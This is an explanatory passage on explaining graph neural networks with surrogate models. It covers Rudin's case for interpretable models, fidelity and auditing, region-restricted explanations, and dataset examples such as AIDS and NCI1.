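Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* calls for using readable models instead. Rudin argues that a surrogate that is not perfectly faithful must be wrong about the model somewhere, and nobody can tell in advance whether it is wrong about the case at hand. She adds that a perfect surrogate would compute the same thing as the model, so the model would no longer be needed.

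The argument is strongest when the explanation has to justify a decision about one person or one drug. An imperfect explanation can be enough for an audit. One of Armgaan and colleagues' datasets is a graph of active and inactive users. Inactive users mostly have active neighbours, but the surrogate's rule for predicting "inactive" required inactive neighbours. They therefore examined the GNN's predictions and found that it was labelling the neighbours of inactive users as inactive too. The surrogate exposed this fault even with 92% agreement. Bahi also regards explanations of a model's overall behaviour as a tool for auditing it before deployment. An audit that finds nothing is less informative, since a fault may lie in the cases where the surrogate and the GNN disagree.

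Another option is to limit the explanation to a stated region. For example, a rule might agree with the model on 88% of all graphs, but on 98% of those with fewer than 30 nodes and only 73% of the larger ones. If 60% of graphs are small, it is more honest to offer the rule for those and no explanation for the rest. Readers must be able to check whether a graph falls in the region. Agreement within the region must also be measured on new graphs, because a search through many possible regions will find some where the rule matches the model well by luck.

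One can also report the disagreement by class, as $\text{Fid}_D$ does, and correct it for chance, as kappa does. Because the model stays in use as the predictor, software can also run the surrogate on every new graph and withhold the explanation whenever the two answers differ. This answers part of Rudin's complaint, since the user then knows when the surrogate disagrees with the model. It does not catch a surrogate that gives the model's answer for a different reason, as one that counts links would on BA-2Motifs.

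When a short surrogate matches the model almost perfectly on realistic graphs, Rudin's advice to replace the model is often right. On the AIDS molecules, Pluska and colleagues' rule about the number of atoms was over 99% accurate. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* later found the same rule. Two of its three models that included a linear rule on atom counts relied on that rule in at least nine of ten training runs. A GNN therefore adds little on this dataset. On NCI1, by contrast, replacing GIN with AMIGA would lower AUROC by ten points, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong prediction would do.
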